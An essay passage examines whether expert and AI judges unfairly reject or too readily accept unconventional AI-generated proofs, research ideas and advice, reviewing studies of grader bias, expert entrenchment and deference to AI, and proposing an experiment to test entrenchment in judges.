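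There is better evidence of mistakes in the other direction. In February 2026 OpenAI published its own attempts at an earlier set of First Proof problems. After expert feedback, it thought at least five were probably correct, but it had been confident about another that experts later judged wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid says the first round taught the organisers how difficult checking can be. Some of the errors are ones no human who knew the vocabulary would make.

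Referees of human papers learn that someone who handles the routine steps carefully and uses the terms correctly has usually thought about the hard step too. In the June round, the AI solutions often treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed over the most difficult step with a phrase such as "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Careful presentation is no longer a reliable sign of a sound proof when the solution comes from an AI, and this may be the part of the judge's job that most resembles a changed rule. A referee who still relies on that sign will accept wrong proofs, which would be a form of entrenchment that makes experts too lenient.

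The share of correct solutions also varies widely between systems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used some of the June proofs to test AI checkers. It left out one error-prone system and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, or 19 per cent correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third First Proof round, in October, ProofCouncil passed nine problems out of ten, GPT-6 Astra seven, and three other systems four, three and none. The pass mark allowed minor errors, and the problems and scoring had changed since June, so these figures don't measure progress. They also cover all the solutions, not only the unconventional ones. But a referee who treated the best system's proofs with the suspicion the worst system's deserved would reject many correct ones.

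### Proposals that nobody can check yet

Reviewers can't check a research proposal line by line, because the result it promises does not exist yet. They had trouble with unusual proposals long before AI systems wrote any. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues modified a grant competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers and hid the names of applicants and reviewers. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

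Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. They measured how close a reviewer's work was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers.

A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of the proposals scored lower. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with the closest reviewers scoring about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved the average proposal about 32 places.

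Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference between specialists and outsiders in how much they penalised novelty. This is some evidence against entrenchment, which should have made the specialists penalise it more. But the outsiders were also distinguished medical researchers, so the study can't show how novices would have judged. It also didn't measure how good the proposals were. Very novel proposals may fail more often, in which case the reviewers had some reason to mark them down.

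*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that specialists rated AI systems' research ideas about language-model prompting as more novel than people's ideas and about equally feasible. These ratings don't show whether the specialists would have funded the ideas. Reviewers of AI ideas also agree only weakly with one another. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) took 98 of the ideas, half of them from AI systems, repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and compared the groups' ratings. The correlation was 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

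So one specialist's view that an idea was infeasible barely helps predict what another would think. Specialists who shared a rigid picture of a good idea would probably have agreed more, though most ideas had only two ratings and each reviewer might be rigid in a different way. A model trained on their feasibility ratings would learn mostly noise.

### Refusing advice and accepting too much of it

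A judge can also react to the fact that the advice comes from a machine. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) had online participants run a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to workers with different skills. In one version, the chef left after two of the six rounds, and the players had to unlearn their strategy. An algorithm compared earlier players' records with the best possible play and produced a short tip to correct the difference that hurt performance most.

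Players who saw the algorithm's tip improved more than players who saw no tip or a tip from another source, such as experienced players. They combined the tip with what they had learned on their own, and it helped them overcome their resistance to strategies that seemed wrong. The players had two rounds of practice and could see immediately whether the advice worked. An expert with twenty years of practice and no quick feedback might resist for longer.

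Some judges accept AI mistakes too readily. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers were more likely to let a wrongly harsh grade stand when they believed an AI system had given it. In another experiment, members of the public answered 46 per cent of questions correctly without help, 71 per cent when a chatbot gave good advice and 31 per cent when it gave bad advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time, so the invented novices who accept half of the wrong solutions may be unrealistically sceptical.

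Deference could hide entrenchment in an experiment. If a specialist dislikes an unfamiliar solution but trusts its source, the two effects may cancel out, and the specialist will look open-minded without having understood the solution.

### When a computer does the checking

In some fields, a solution can be verified without an expert's approval. Mathematicians, for example, can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, whether or not experts like the approach. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A model that gets its reward from a proof checker isn't penalized for a correct but unconventional proof.

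The checker doesn't decide whether a proof is interesting, so that judgment still depends on taste. Bloom was a little less surprised by the disproof of Erdős's conjecture after learning that it was a counterexample built by generalising the old grid, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the truth, because it was easier to imagine a machine finding a counterexample by luck. Both were judging what the result meant, and an entrenched expert could get that wrong while being right about whether the result was correct.

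Games also provide an independent check because players can see who wins, which is how move 37 and AlphaZero's odd-looking chess moves earned their reputation. Computer code can be checked only partly in this way. Automatic tests can show that an unusual program gives the right outputs on the cases tried, but a reviewer still has to judge whether others will be able to maintain it. The results of a treatment plan can take years to appear, and even then one patient's recovery is weak evidence. Entrenched judges are likely to do most harm where the check is slow and everyone relies on expert opinion in the meantime.

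### Whether an AI judge would do better

Expert time is scarce, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges. A model has no career stake in conventional methods, but it has learned from many conventional solutions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions to olympiad-style problems. The two mostly agreed, but the grader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions and sometimes missed high-level logical errors.

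In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge marked 29 AI proofs as wrong. Human experts agreed about 26 of them but found the other three correct. The judge had compared those three with a fuller human proof and objected that they left out the case of the cube, which the statement to be proved did not require. These three proofs are the clearest cases of a rejected answer that turned out to be right.

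AI judges can be slow to accept valid arguments for other reasons. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI verifier that failed to validate a correct research proof in three attempts. It succeeded only after the researchers supplied a sketch of the reference solution and an assumption that the proof had left unstated. Even then, it raised two objections before overriding them. Expertise would probably have helped here, because a human specialist would have known the unstated convention.

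A judge's familiarity with a style may matter too. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) was built on OpenAI's o3 model. Its errors were close to balanced overall, with 10.8 per cent of solutions scored more than a point too high and 12.2 per cent too low. But it misjudged 28.9 per cent of o3's own solutions, a higher share than for either of the other models.

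Automated checks of research ideas show how easily a judge can be too strict or too lenient. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) examined AI-generated ideas that researchers later carried out in papers. Human annotators read 45 of these ideas and judged that 28 had been new at the time and 17 had not. The table shows how many ideas some of the checks rejected as not new.

| Automated check | Rejected, out of 28 new ideas | Rejected, out of 17 old ideas |
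|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 27 | 17 |
| AI Scientist, second version | 14 | 10 |
| AI Scientist, first version | 11 | 11 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 |

ResearchAgent rejected almost every idea, including all the old ones. ScholarEval accepted all the good ideas but failed to catch any of the old ones. These proportions are rough, because the audit deliberately included some ideas that checks had rejected and only one annotator read each idea. Even so, a model trained to satisfy the strictest check would rarely have been rewarded for proposing the new ideas that researchers went on to use.

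### Language models under altered rules

An AI judge would have an advantage over people if it could follow a changed rule as soon as someone stated it, but in tests, models haven't done this reliably. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gave models elementary school problems with subtle changes that altered the solution, and they often recited the solution to the familiar version. Showing them the original problem or other altered ones as examples helped, but a gap of more than 30 per cent remained between scores on altered and original problems.

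*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gave models written rules for unfamiliar games. One farming game lacked two rules that common sense would supply, so a player who bought or grew one commodity lost any others. The game was still playable, but the models sometimes applied corrected rules instead of the ones they were given. A judge that did this with a new tax law would mark a correct return as wrong. People similarly fill in what normally happens, as the baseball fans did with the runner at first base. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had much more trouble revising a conclusion after the evidence in a game changed than ignoring the history of a previous game.

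In medicine, *MedEinst* (2026) tested for the Einstellung effect by changing details of a case so that the usual diagnosis no longer fitted. Larger models diagnosed ordinary cases better but were no more robust to the changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate on the ordinary cases, yet its "bias trap rate" was 60.9 per cent, significantly higher than that of less capable models. This resembles the larger drop that experts showed at altered bridge. It does not show that weaker models diagnosed the altered cases better, since a model can avoid the trap and still get the diagnosis wrong. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may do better.

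Training on success alone could make such habits hard to lose. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes text puzzles in which a player escapes a room by using the right tool on each obstacle. Normally the obvious tool, such as a key for a chest, works 80 per cent of the time and the other tool does nothing. In a changed world the obvious tool never works and the other one does, but a failure looks the same in both worlds.

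A player who starts by giving the changed world a 1 per cent chance can reason like the learner in the earlier example who allowed for a change of rule. Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five, so after three failures the player should try the other tool. But a model that learns only from its rewards will learn to switch only if it sometimes tries the other tool instead of the key and escapes. A model whose unconventional solutions the judges always reject has much the same problem, because it is never rewarded for them.

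### An experiment on the judges

None of these studies directly tests whether entrenchment affects the people who judge AI solutions, and apparently no other study does. Such a test would need solutions whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as computer-verified proofs. Researchers could collect conventional and unconventional proofs of the same theorems and insert a subtle error into a copy of each. Specialists not otherwise involved in the study would rate how conventional each proof was. Long-serving experts in the area, recent graduates and able mathematicians from other fields would then judge ordinary prose versions of the proofs.

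If entrenchment makes experts reject what they don't recognise, those with more years in the area should accept fewer of the correct unconventional proofs than younger specialists who are just as good at spotting the inserted errors, even though they judge conventional proofs at least as well. A general reluctance to accept proofs would also lower acceptance of the conventional ones, so the researchers could separate it from a bias against unconventional ones. They would also have to measure beforehand how stable each person's knowledge is, for instance with the repeated sorting task suggested earlier as a test of Dane's theory.

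Half of the judges could be told that a person wrote the proofs, to control for distrust of AI or deference to it. Some could have ten minutes for each proof and others a day. If experts reject unusual proofs mainly because they lack time to check them, a day should remove most of the bias. If the bias remained even when judges had a day and could check the proof in full, that would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment.

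In a second stage, the proportion of unconventional proofs that were correct would rise from 20 to 90 per cent. The judges would not be told of the change, but they would learn after each verdict whether it was right. Any judge might start out too strict, but an entrenched one would stay strict for longer. The researchers could count how many proofs each group needed to see before it accepted unconventional ones more readily. They could also test whether telling the judges about the new proportion removed the difference between the groups.

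The experiment would take a lot of expert time. QEDBench's 48 graders spent more than 1,000 hours on university-level proofs, and research-level proofs take longer. Shorter tasks allow larger panels of judges. In *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a robotic arm in a NASA competition. Repeating the experiment with engineering designs would also be useful because the researchers could build some of the rejected ones and see whether they worked.
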